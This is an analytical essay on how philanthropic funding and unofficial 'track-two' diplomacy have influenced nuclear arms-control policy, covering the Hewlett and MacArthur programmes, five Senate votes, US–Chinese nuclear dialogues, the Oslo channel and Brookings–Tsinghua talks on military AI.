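When the Hewlett Foundation returned to nuclear issues in 2008, it thought the field had plenty of research but too little advocacy. Before 2008, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), organisations often wrote reports separately, whether or not anyone in government was considering the subject. Hewlett paid for advocates and communications training as well as research. Its programme officers brought grantees and other funders together to agree on who would do what. ORS Impact calls this combination of research, advocacy and coordination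 a "three-legged stool".

The Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco organisation that raises money from other donors and passes it on to groups working on nuclear weapons issues, did much of the coordination. As a public charity, Ploughshares can do some lobbying, which a private foundation like Hewlett cannot. Hewlett also gave general-support grants, which organisations could spend as they liked. One organisation used the money to pay for a half-time communications officer, who recruited other organisations to the campaign for New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons.

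### Evaluations that the funder pays for

Foundations often hire consultants to judge the results, and the consulting firm ORS Impact evaluated both Hewlett's and MacArthur's nuclear programmes. Evaluators can most easily count publications, meetings and press coverage. It is harder to establish whether officials took notice, and harder still to connect a grant to a law or a treaty. According to Geoffrey Wiseman, a former grant officer cited in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025), funders once counted a publication as impact but now usually want more. The study draws on more than 40 interviews and itself received a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, one of the main nuclear funders.

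Evaluations of this kind need to be read with care because the foundation chooses the evaluator, agrees the questions and may hire the same firm again. Of the 35 people ORS Impact interviewed about Hewlett's programme, 26 also had an interest in the findings, as grantees, other funders, or Hewlett's own staff and advisers. Hewlett's programme officers judged that more than 80 per cent of the grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact doubted that the grantees' reports were candid, because a grantee that admitted missing a target might lose its next grant.

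Hewlett made 128 grants worth $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014, and more than half the money went to five organisations. It set over 100 policy targets, from agreements between the United States and Russia to Senate approval of the test-ban treaty. ORS Impact evaluated the programme by looking for cases where the money had made a difference, rather than by counting the targets met, and gave most prominence to the New START campaign. The evaluation also credited Hewlett and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with a code of conduct for companies that export nuclear power plants, and found that grants had built expertise in Turkey and Brazil.

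ORS Impact defended this approach by comparing policy change to an iceberg, with a treaty or law as the visible tip and contacts, skills and alliances below the water. A programme officer made the same case on the Hewlett Foundation website. The comparison is reasonable, since a campaign may need years of preparation before it has any chance of winning a vote. But it also makes failure very hard to recognise. Grantees first told ORS Impact that work on US–Chinese relations had stalled or not succeeded. When the interviewers asked further, the grantees said the two countries had moved towards a common language for discussing nuclear security. Almost any programme could report some achievement of this kind if the interviewer kept asking.

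MacArthur spent about four times as much as Hewlett, making 228 grants worth $100.8 million between October 2014 and June 2020. ORS Impact found no clear "line of sight" from the progress so far to either the 2025 or the 2030 goal. Grantees had reached senior congressional staff, but only a few members of Congress had become more engaged. Top officials in the first Trump administration were even harder to influence, because they questioned the value of the agreements that grantees wanted to protect.

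The smaller successes on ORS Impact's list include the closure of a plutonium-fuel plant in South Carolina and a decision to fund research on whether submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for weapons. The plant had run billions of dollars over budget, which gave the government a strong reason of its own to close it. The number of nuclear-armed states had not risen, but ORS Impact could not connect that to the grants.

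ORS Impact's evaluation is more credible than a favourable one would be, because it told a client that its plan was not working. The MacArthur Foundation warns that the findings apply only to its own strategy and that any broader use of them is "a misuse". That is fair for the 2025 and 2030 deadlines, which MacArthur chose, but grantees' difficulty in reaching more than a few members of Congress would matter to any funder with similar aims.

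The two programmes probably differed more in timing than in quality. Hewlett began its programme because policy already seemed likely to change. In 2007, four former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama then won the presidency. MacArthur's programme was less than a year old when Donald Trump was elected. A funder will tend to look more effective if it starts when a president is about to act than if it starts just before he is replaced, even if it pays for similar work.

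### After the largest funder left

Hewlett made its last nuclear grants in 2014. It had always meant the programme to be temporary, but other funders told ORS Impact that the exit felt abrupt. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would also leave, after a final round of grants worth about $30 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that nearly half of the ten core organisations the foundation supported had secured some replacement money, but most worried about whether they could carry on as before. Onderco attributes both foundations' departures to a lack of measurable progress on policy. The funders he interviewed were frustrated about this but pleased to have brought new people into the debate.

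Foundations had been leaving the field for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants on international security in 1984 and 25 in 1994. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur provided $15 million. Toma expected a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, to make up much of the loss. Later estimates put the remaining funding at $30 million to $40 million a year. By Toma's figures, the American government spent more than 1,300 times as much on nuclear weapons as private donors worldwide spent on nuclear issues.

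Carnegie now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder in the field. In April 2025 it started a consortium with Longview and others, with initial funding of up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). The consortium received nearly 500 applications for its first round. It funded twelve of them, with grants totaling $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

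Carnegie announced $8.2 million of its own grants on the same day. About $3 million of this went to projects from the consortium's round, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026), so adding the two totals would count that money twice. Applications for a second round closed in May 2026, with decisions expected towards the end of the year, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026). The new money is welcome to organisations that lost MacArthur funding, but on these figures it does not replace that funding.

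### Five tests in the Senate

The votes below are among the best-known decisions that foundations and their grantees tried to influence. They are not a random sample, because campaigns that never reached a vote have mostly been forgotten.

| Year | Decision | Senators on the campaigners' side | Senators against | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Pay to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons | 86 | 8 | Majority |
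| 1992 | Halt American nuclear tests | 68 | 26 | Majority |
| 1999 | Approve the test-ban treaty | 48 | 51 | Two-thirds |
| 2010 | Approve New START | 71 | 26 | Two-thirds |
| 2015 | Block a resolution rejecting the Iran agreement | 42 | 58 | 41 votes enough to block |

The test-ban treaty failed even though it had six more votes in support than the Iran agreement, which survived. Voting rules determine how much support a campaign needs, and campaigners cannot change those rules in time, however much money or skill they have.

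### Nunn–Lugar, 1991

In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using part of the American defence budget to help, but they withdrew the plan because Congress was unwilling to send aid to Moscow during a recession at home.

Carnegie, which had run a programme on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, had meanwhile been funding a study of the danger led by Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard. The study concluded that there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*, Carter estimated that without American technical help the Soviets could dismantle only 2,000 weapons a year and would need seven years to finish. He presented the findings to Nunn and to Richard Lugar, an influential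 Republican, who then brought in other senators. On 25 November the Senate approved up to $500 million, which the final law reduced to $400 million.

Nunn later said that Carter's report "had an astounding effect", in remarks preserved on the Clinton White House website. He was giving up some of the credit, so his testimony is stronger evidence than a foundation's. He remembered withdrawing the first plan in late September and building a consensus over three or four weeks in November, but the newspaper reported on 22 November that the first plan had died only the week before. If the newspaper is right, the Senate reversed itself in less than two weeks, which makes it more likely that something specific changed senators' minds.

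Other things had changed besides the report. The new bill was narrower than the old one, and its sponsors presented it as a matter of national security instead of foreign aid. Officials from the Soviet weapons complex visited Washington to ask for help, and Senator Ted Stevens told his colleagues that they had made a compelling case. In an account published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lugar recalls that he and Nunn had been meeting Russians for about five years and had learned from them about the country's troubles. Carnegie was involved in some of these contacts. In Budjeryn's interview *Sen. Sam Nunn* (2017), Nunn recalls that it sponsored a conference he attended in Budapest in August 1991, the month in which hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev.

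Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, concluded that Congress might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but not as fast. His most useful sources were the recollections of people who had worked on the law and had reason to be proud of it. His conclusion still fits the dates well. Nunn wanted to help before he saw the study, and the study gave him an argument that other senators accepted.

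Several of the outsiders who had designed the policy soon joined the government. Carter ran the programme at the Pentagon from 1993, and his assistant at Harvard and his programme chair at Carnegie also took government posts, according to the Department of War, the name the Pentagon now uses. They could therefore make sure the policy was carried out, which few campaigners get to do.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later complained that the programme had become a bureaucracy and had done relatively little. But by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their Soviet warheads to Russia, and American money had paid for some of the work. Most of the cooperation with Russia ended in 2014, but this did not reverse the programme's earlier dismantling of missiles and submarines.

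### Two votes on nuclear testing

The 1992 law halted American tests for nine months, allowed up to fifteen more over the next three years, and then banned them unless another country tested. Physicians' groups, environmentalists and arms-control organisations had campaigned for a halt since the 1980s, and the American seismologists who worked in Kazakhstan had weakened the argument that nobody could detect cheating. The Wilson Center's *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* summarises an interview with Onderco's project in which Daryl Kimball, who worked on the campaign at Physicians for Social Responsibility, counts the decline in testing among civil society's successes.

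The end of the Cold War, rather than the campaign, may explain the vote. Moscow had stopped testing in October 1991 and France in April 1992, so senators could support a halt without appearing to disarm alone. The campaigners had helped to build support for the halt over several years, but President George H. W. Bush objected to the restriction. He signed the bill a month before an election, largely because it also contained money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

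President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 instead of carrying out the permitted tests, and in 1996 he signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere. Krepon argues in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, an appeal for more funding, that a treaty to end testing was "inconceivable without intense backing". Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) tells potential donors that "we were there for the first test-ban treaties", but Kennedy and Khrushchev concluded the first in 1963, eighteen years before Ploughshares was founded.

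The treaty still needed the Senate's approval. In July 1999, all 45 Democratic senators wrote to the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee demanding hearings and a vote, which arms-control groups had also been seeking. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly been collecting commitments to vote against the treaty. At the end of September, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks. Democrats accepted, then found they were far short of the 67 votes they needed.

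The treaty's supporters included 32 Nobel laureates in physics, and polls showed a large majority of Americans in favour. But six former defence secretaries opposed it, and the directors of the nuclear-weapons laboratories gave senators mixed testimony on whether they could maintain the arsenal indefinitely without testing. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. Clinton's impeachment trial had ended that February, and some Republicans may have been unwilling to give him a victory, though Kyl and others had objected to the treaty itself for years.

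A decade later, Hewlett made approval of the same treaty one of its targets. ORS Impact found that Hewlett kept the target even after some interviewees thought the chance of approval had passed, when it could have been preparing for a better opportunity. President Obama never asked the Senate for another vote.

The 1992 testing halt was much more durable than the treaty campaign. The United States had not exploded another nuclear weapon by October 2025, when Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

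### New START, 2010

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed inspections to check compliance. Ploughshares coordinated the campaign for Senate approval, organising former military officers and religious leaders as well as the usual arms-control groups. According to the Wilson Center's summary, Joseph Cirincione, Ploughshares' president at the time, attributed the Senate's approval partly to coordination among funders and organisations. ORS Impact reached a similar conclusion, although it said Hewlett's money was unlikely to have been the sole cause. Many of its interviewees did not know that Hewlett had made Ploughshares' coordinating role possible.

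The best rival explanation is Obama's promise to Republicans of about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The country's military leaders supported the treaty, as did five former Republican secretaries of state in a joint article. In December thirteen Republican senators voted for it. As with the MX missile in the 1980s, disarmament groups helped to win an agreement made partly in exchange for money for nuclear weapons.

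With 97 senators voting, the treaty would have failed if seven of its 71 supporters had opposed it. To show that the campaign was decisive, a researcher would need to find seven senators who would have voted no without it and who had not already been persuaded by the money or the generals. The campaign more plausibly helped keep the treaty on the Senate's calendar in the crowded last weeks of the session, when Kyl was arguing for a delay. But the White House and the Democratic leaders also badly wanted the vote.

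New START took effect in 2011, and the two countries extended it for five years in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Toma had predicted this in 2022, arguing that the treaty allowed no further extension and that the war in Ukraine made a new treaty unlikely.

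### The Iran agreement, 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement was not a treaty, so President Obama did not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Under a law passed that May, Congress could block sanctions relief by rejecting the agreement, but Obama could veto the rejection. In September Senate Democrats stopped the rejection from reaching him by using a filibuster, which lets 41 senators keep a measure from coming to a vote.

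Ploughshares gave grants to many of the organisations that supported the agreement, including the Arms Control Association, Brookings and the liberal Jewish group J Street. Richard Garwin, the physicist who had advised Soviet scientists against copying Star Wars, and 28 other scientists wrote to Obama to praise the agreement's technical terms. The opponents had far more money for advertising. One group linked to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC planned to spend at least $20 million.

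The dispute over the grants began in May 2016, when *The New York Times Magazine* published a profile of Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser. Rhodes said that the White House had "created an echo chamber" of outside experts, who "were saying things that validated what we had given them to say", and he named Ploughshares among the groups the White House had used. Reporters then noticed that Ploughshares had given the broadcaster NPR a $100,000 grant that covered reporting on Iran. NPR denied that the money had influenced its coverage. Ploughshares had disclosed its grants in its annual report, but readers who saw several institutes praising the agreement may not have known that they shared a funder.

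Critics took the profile as proof that the groups were repeating the White House's message for money. The order of events counts against the strongest version of this charge. ORS Impact was already describing Hewlett grantees' work in support of the talks in March 2015, four months before there was an agreement to promote, and arms-control groups had wanted a negotiated limit on Iran's programme for years, so they did not need persuading. But Rhodes's account also weakens the case that the groups changed policy. By his telling, the government supplied the ideas and the talking points, and the outsiders carried them to Congress and the press.

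The groups probably did not change the result. Every Republican senator and four Democrats opposed the agreement, and the House voted against approving it by 269 to 162, but those majorities were too small to override a veto in either chamber. The filibuster helped Obama politically by sparing him from having to use his veto, but the agreement would have gone ahead without it. The groups may have helped persuade undecided Democrats, as did Obama and the ambassadors of the other powers, who met senators that August.

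Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, three months after Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. In October, when the UN resolution endorsing the agreement was due to expire, Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the agreement. Because the agreement was a political commitment and not a treaty, Obama had avoided a two-thirds vote in the Senate that he would certainly have lost, but Trump could also withdraw without a vote in Congress.

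### Willing officials and enough votes

Outside groups were most effective when an official already wanted to act but lacked something the groups could supply. Nunn wanted to help Moscow but needed a technical case. The senators who wrote the testing law needed assurance that a halt could be verified, and Obama needed organised support for New START. The official could be a legislator rather than the president, as when Congress imposed the testing halt on a president who disliked it.

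A united opposition defeats an outside campaign only if it has enough votes to block the measure. Republicans were more united against the Iran agreement than against the test-ban treaty, but they lost on the agreement because the rules required far more votes to stop it than to stop the treaty.

The same pattern would appear even if outside groups had no influence, because officials who already have enough votes usually win. Showing that the groups mattered therefore requires evidence that they changed something. That evidence is good for Nunn–Lugar, where the Senate reversed itself within weeks and the main sponsor credits the report. There is a reasonable case that campaigners and seismologists helped make the 1992 halt possible. For New START, the evidence comes mostly from people who ran or funded the campaign. The votes on the Iran agreement suggest that the groups were useful to the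 White House but not necessary.

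## How track-two talks work and how they are assessed

Unofficial talks between rival countries take place in private and, unlike votes in Congress, seldom produce a publicly recorded decision. Their influence depends on practical steps, from finding a sponsor to briefing officials afterwards, and the talks can fail at any of them. The US–Chinese nuclear dialogue from 2004 to 2019 is unusually well documented because several participants later wrote about what it had and had not achieved.

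### Sponsors and participants

The dialogue began because American officials knew little about China's nuclear thinking and had almost no official way to ask about it. Roberts (2020) reports in *Taking Stock* that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. American think tanks organised them with Chinese institutes linked to the armed forces and the Foreign Ministry.

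A government sponsor can get officials to pay attention, but it can also end the talks when it loses patience, as the Pentagon did. Foreign money can make it easier for opponents to attack cooperation as a Western project. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye found that some prominent Middle Eastern groups could not have survived without American or other outside funding.

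Funding may also influence what participants discuss. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, interviewed 19 organisers of Israeli–Palestinian projects. Some thought the Israeli occupation was a critical cause of the conflict but still ran projects that dealt only with prejudice and other psychological matters. Çuhadar and Dayton suggest that funding may be easier to get for some kinds of work than for others.

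Most of these organisers sought influence mainly by inviting the right people, usually a mix of experts and the politically well connected. People close to a government can report back to it, but they may only repeat its position. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recall in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that Chinese delegates came to the early meetings with prepared talking points. More independent people may speak freely but have nobody in government to report to. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants favoured official nuclear talks, and one told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

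Kaye advises organisers to consider inviting some opponents of cooperation, since they may later hold important posts. Women are rarely invited. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) studied talks on the wars in Yemen and Syria. None of its detailed examples of influence came from a project that women had led or taken part in. Interviewees blamed this on the warring parties' unwillingness to listen to women.

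### Inside the meetings

Most such talks follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants do not reveal who said what. Officials at the US–Chinese meetings also spoke in a private capacity, so they could try out ideas their governments had not approved. A leak can do serious harm. Women in talks on Yemen and Syria, for example, faced persecution and attacks on social media.

Participants may also tell the other side too much. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a paper about talks on AI, point out that someone may disclose sensitive information on purpose, to build trust, or by accident, because the subject is hard to discuss without it. Collecting information can be a legitimate aim of the talks. The Americans started the nuclear dialogue partly to find out what China wanted, and the Chinese could reasonably do the same. But a legislature that suspects its side of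 giving away too much can end an exchange. The American and Chinese nuclear-weapons laboratories stopped their official exchanges in the late 1990s after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead secrets.

Meetings have to continue for years before people speak frankly. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that this took three to five years in the US–Chinese dialogue, and that the two sides needed four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. The Chinese associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they were alarmed when an American proposed to strengthen it. Americans used "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither country has a reason to use nuclear weapons or start an arms race, but the Chinese applied it to the whole relationship, including whether the United States would accept China's rise.

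From the late 2000s, Chinese delegates sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, then began sitting along the back wall, and later took seats at the table and presented papers. Small groups and simulated crises made the conversations easier.

Long-running talks can also become repetitive. Wheeler (2014) found a great deal of repetition when he reviewed the meetings in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. American participants complained that one round seldom built on the last.

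### Getting ideas to officials

Officials who did not attend the talks can still use a joint paper. In 2008, American and Chinese scientists published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear-security terms after about two years' work. But a text that both delegations can accept may avoid everything they disagree about. At a 2011 meeting in Hawaii, Linton Brooks, a former American arms negotiator, instead gave the Chinese his own list of proposals, including that the United States notify China before launching a new type of fast, long-range conventional weapon. Americans who took part told Wheeler that even modest ideas rarely led to government action.

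The American organisers consulted the Pentagon and the State Department before each round. Afterwards they briefed officials in Washington and the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear weapons. The organisers knew much less about what the Chinese institutes told their government.

An Israeli organisation that had run talks on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the 2000 Camp David summit. The mediators tried out some of its ideas on the negotiators, but the summit failed. Few organisers seem to plan this carefully. Most of those Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed had only vague ideas of how their influential participants would bring about change, and little interest in learning how officials make decisions.

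Participants may also carry ideas into government themselves. Kaye mentions a Pakistani general who attended several unofficial dialogues, wrote a book in favour of security cooperation and then became ambassador to the United States. Such careers are weak evidence that the dialogues have influence, because organisers look for people who are likely to hold office anyway.

### How researchers judge the results

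The standard for judging track-two talks depends partly on how the term is defined. Guest and Williams use a definition from a book by Peter Jones, a scholar of track-two diplomacy, that includes any unofficial contacts between private citizens or groups, so talks can qualify without affecting a government. Paffenholz and Hashem quote a handbook that counts only activities that support official peacemaking, directly or indirectly. Researchers call the movement of ideas from unofficial to official talks "transfer".

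Kaye distinguishes three stages. During "socialization", participants learn new ideas and perhaps come to see some value in cooperation. "Filtering" spreads those ideas to a wider public through the media, parliaments and other organisations. In the last stage, governments adjust their policies. A dialogue can succeed at the first stage but fail at the other two.

Kaye found roughly this in the Middle East. In the 1990s about 100 unofficial events there drew some 750 influential people, an estimated 200 of them from the armed forces. Many participants learned the vocabulary of arms control, and she believes their ideas influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. But the ideas hardly spread beyond the participants, who often thought it too dangerous to promote them in public.

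Kaye thinks South Asian talks went further. India and Pakistan adopted several confidence-building measures that unofficial groups had discussed earlier, including advance notice of ballistic-missile tests. This does not prove that the groups influenced the two governments, which had obvious reasons of their own to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. Kaye suggests that South Asian talks had an easier task because the public was more willing to accept reconciliation. She also warns that some participants in track-two talks have left with a worse opinion of the other side.

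Ideas from track-two talks can reach decision-makers through advisers and papers, or reach the public through campaigns that make people readier to accept a compromise. Çuhadar and Dayton listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects from between 1992 and 2004. After official negotiations collapsed in 2000, the number of projects aimed at a political outcome fell from 28 to 9, while the number aimed at better relationships stayed at 14. The later period was shorter, which explains some of the fall, but organisers also had less reason to send proposals to decision-makers when nobody was negotiating, and some turned to the public instead.

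Çuhadar and Dayton single out Ronald Fisher's study of nine violent, long-running conflicts as one of the few systematic comparisons. Fisher concluded that unofficial workshops often helped the wider peace effort. But all nine conflicts had workshops, so the study cannot show how often peace efforts would have gone equally well without them. In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Çuhadar (2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and found that they contributed mostly to the negotiation process and much less to its outcome.

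From 31 interviews and workshops with 25 people, Paffenholz and Hashem drew the bleaker conclusion that transfer in Yemen and Syria had largely failed, mainly because the official talks had stalled. Like most work on the subject, their study relied on people with a stake in track-two talks. The Princeton University group did the same, interviewing 80 organisers and participants.

### The Oslo channel

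In December 1991 Israel and a Palestinian delegation began official talks in Washington. Sanders, in *Honest brokers?*, counts ten rounds without an agreement. Israel would not negotiate openly with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), so the Palestinians in Washington had to take instructions from leaders who were not there.

In January 1993 two Israeli academics began meeting PLO representatives secretly in Norway. The academics kept Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, informed, but the government could disown them if the talks leaked. Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran a Norwegian research institute, had met people on both sides while arranging a survey of living conditions in Gaza and the West Bank. He told The National (2023) that the two sides first had to get to know each other and establish that both were acting in good faith.

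The academics and the PLO representatives had drafted a declaration of principles by the time Israel sent the head of its Foreign Ministry in May, after which the talks became official negotiations. In *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*, Waage traces how Norway changed over the same months from a discreet host into an active mediator. The two sides initialled an agreement in August and signed it at the White House on 13 September. American officials had known about the channel, but according to Sanders the result stunned them.

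This is a very clear case of transfer, because officials took over the same meetings and worked from an existing draft. It is harder to say how much the unofficial method contributed. The Oslo talks gave Israel direct contact with the PLO, which the Washington talks lacked, and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin chose to use it. A secret official channel might have worked as well if he had been willing to open one, but starting with academics let him find out what the PLO would accept before he took that risk. Historians depend heavily on participants' accounts, because the Norwegian Foreign Ministry's archive has no papers on the talks from January to September 1993.

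The agreement did not lead to a final settlement. Some critics say the negotiators relied too much on secrecy and did too little to win over ordinary Israelis and Palestinians. Waage points to the great inequality of power between the two sides, which a weak mediator like Norway could not correct. An unofficial channel can therefore produce an agreement that does not last.

### Fifteen years without official talks

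The sponsors of the US–Chinese nuclear dialogue hoped that it too would lead to official talks. Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part, conclude in their review that it failed to. The Pentagon agency behind the dialogue also paid for the review.

Attendance at the dialogue's Beijing meetings grew from fewer than 30 people in 2004 to more than 80, including generals, diplomats and weapons scientists. After Presidents Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would advise their government to accept official talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. The Chinese government still refused, because it expected the Americans to demand details of its nuclear forces and thought that, as the weaker power, it had too much to lose.

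After repeated American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began to argue that these were unnecessary because the unofficial talks were going so well. The Americans warned that this could end the dialogue. China did not host the meetings planned for 2018 and 2019, and it sent less senior people to the last sessions in Hawaii. The Pentagon then stopped funding the dialogue.

Beijing seems more likely to have used the dialogue as an excuse to avoid official talks than to have avoided them because the dialogue had become a substitute. If the dialogue had been the main obstacle, Beijing should have been more willing to hold official talks after it ended. But official nuclear talks resumed only in November 2023 and soon stalled, according to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*. This is only a rough test, because the pandemic and worsening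 relations also got in the way.

The Americans did learn from the talks. They shared more information than the Chinese, but most of it was already public, whereas the Chinese seldom discussed such matters anywhere else. In one example from Wheeler, Chinese speakers explained their fear that American warships with advanced interceptors might sail close to the United States and shoot down China's retaliatory missiles. Most of the Americans had not thought of this, because their navy did not normally plan to put such ships there. Wheeler nevertheless calls the talks' contribution to understanding China's nuclear plans "modest and slow". In Roberts's collection, the retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu is more positive, calling the meetings successful and a valuable learning experience.

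Participants' statements can also mislead. The Chinese participants insisted that Beijing would not seek as many nuclear weapons as the United States, though they added that it might need a larger and more varied force. The Pentagon later estimated that China's arsenal had grown by more than 20 per cent between 2021 and 2023. China still had far fewer weapons than the United States, so the growth was consistent with the assurance, but anyone who remembered only the assurance would have been poorly prepared for the growth.

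### NTI's talks on nuclear security

Since 2018, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has held talks with Chinese experts on a less divisive subject, how to protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. Its partners are the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and a state technical centre. They last met in July 2026, at a training centre near Beijing that the US and Chinese governments built together. NTI says that rivalry has derailed official work on nuclear security and that participants at the meeting identified opportunities for the governments to cooperate.

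In NTI's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* (2026), Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the organisation, reports that both delegations agreed that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities and that humans should remain involved wherever those facilities use AI. They also wanted to help shape the 2027 review of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. Thorpe concludes that continuing the talks is "essential for preserving cooperation" even when official diplomacy has stalled.

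His account is good evidence that the experts agreed, but he names no regulation or government decision that changed as a result. They had also chosen a fairly easy subject to agree on, since neither government wants terrorists to obtain nuclear material. The training centre came from a 2011 agreement between the governments, so it is better evidence for official diplomacy than for track two. NTI will have a much stronger case if, at the 2027 conference, the United States and China jointly support a proposal that these experts worked out first.

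NTI has also started talks with Chinese experts on "fail-safe" measures, which are meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. After the second round, NTI (2026) listed specific next steps, including a joint statement by the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a third round in Beijing around October 2026. Outsiders can check whether governments issue such a statement, but not whether participants understand each other better.

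### Is contact a result in itself?

Conveners often argue that staying in touch is worthwhile even if no agreement follows. At a 2026 workshop in China, NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, called dialogue between competitors "critical for managing risks", according to NTI. The argument has some merit, because talks cost very little compared with defence budgets and can reveal a change of mood early. Santoro and Gromoll say that Chinese delegates' growing hostility to American alliances was noticeable in the meetings. The dialogue also usually survived quarrels over arms sales to Taiwan, which more than once led Beijing to suspend official military contacts. And if leaders decide to negotiate, as Rabin did, they may need people who already know the other side.

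But if contact alone counts as success, no meeting can fail, so the claim is useful only if conveners accept that some evidence would count against it. The strongest such evidence would be that contact stops when relations deteriorate, since that is when it is supposed to help. This happened to the US–Chinese dialogue in 2018 and 2019, and Kaye observes that unofficial channels may be hardest to create when countries most need them. It would also count against the claim if a government sent steadily less senior people, or if officials never thought to use the contacts in a crisis. A government might also use the meetings to look cooperative while refusing to negotiate. Santoro, in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, now recommends that unofficial talks work towards official ones and then support them.

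The value of any one dialogue also depends on what other contacts exist. A survey that Wheeler cites found 269 unofficial dialogues in the Asia-Pacific region in 2008, on subjects from security to disaster relief. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese foundation held their fifteenth annual security dialogue. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, has supported another series that covers nuclear deterrence and AI. With so many meetings, a dialogue whose organiser claims to be maintaining contact may only be adding to contact that would continue without it.

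The claim is stronger for the Pentagon-funded dialogue, because few others dealt with nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese scientific academies continued their own arms-control talks after that dialogue closed. But according to Dawn, the informal meeting devoted to nuclear arms that American and Chinese experts held in Shanghai in 2024 was their first in five years.

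## Unofficial US–Chinese talks on military AI

American and Chinese experts were still meeting about AI in 2026, seven years after the Pentagon-funded nuclear dialogue ended. The longest-running series, between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, began in October 2019. Its American leader has claimed a part in the November 2024 statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, one of the few things the two governments have agreed on about military AI.

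### Nine meetings and a glossary

John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American team at first. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who headed the Tsinghua centre, led the Chinese team. The teams met outside both countries. By their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the talks had lasted through a pandemic and a change of American president.

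The participants wanted to learn how each country decides where to use AI in its national-security systems, and whether they could agree on limits. Brookings lists several understandings they reached. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, particularly the rules against attacking civilians and causing them excessive harm, and should operate under "appropriate" human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The first two understandings leave both governments a lot of freedom, since neither proposes to ignore the laws of war and "appropriate" could describe almost any practice. The understanding about nuclear weapons is much more specific.

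At Munich the teams also discussed the first six entries in a glossary, which covered weapons in general, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons, lethality, human–machine interaction, and autonomy and automation. They compared the definitions their governments had already published. They did not write shared ones because they did not want to settle for only what both sides could agree on.

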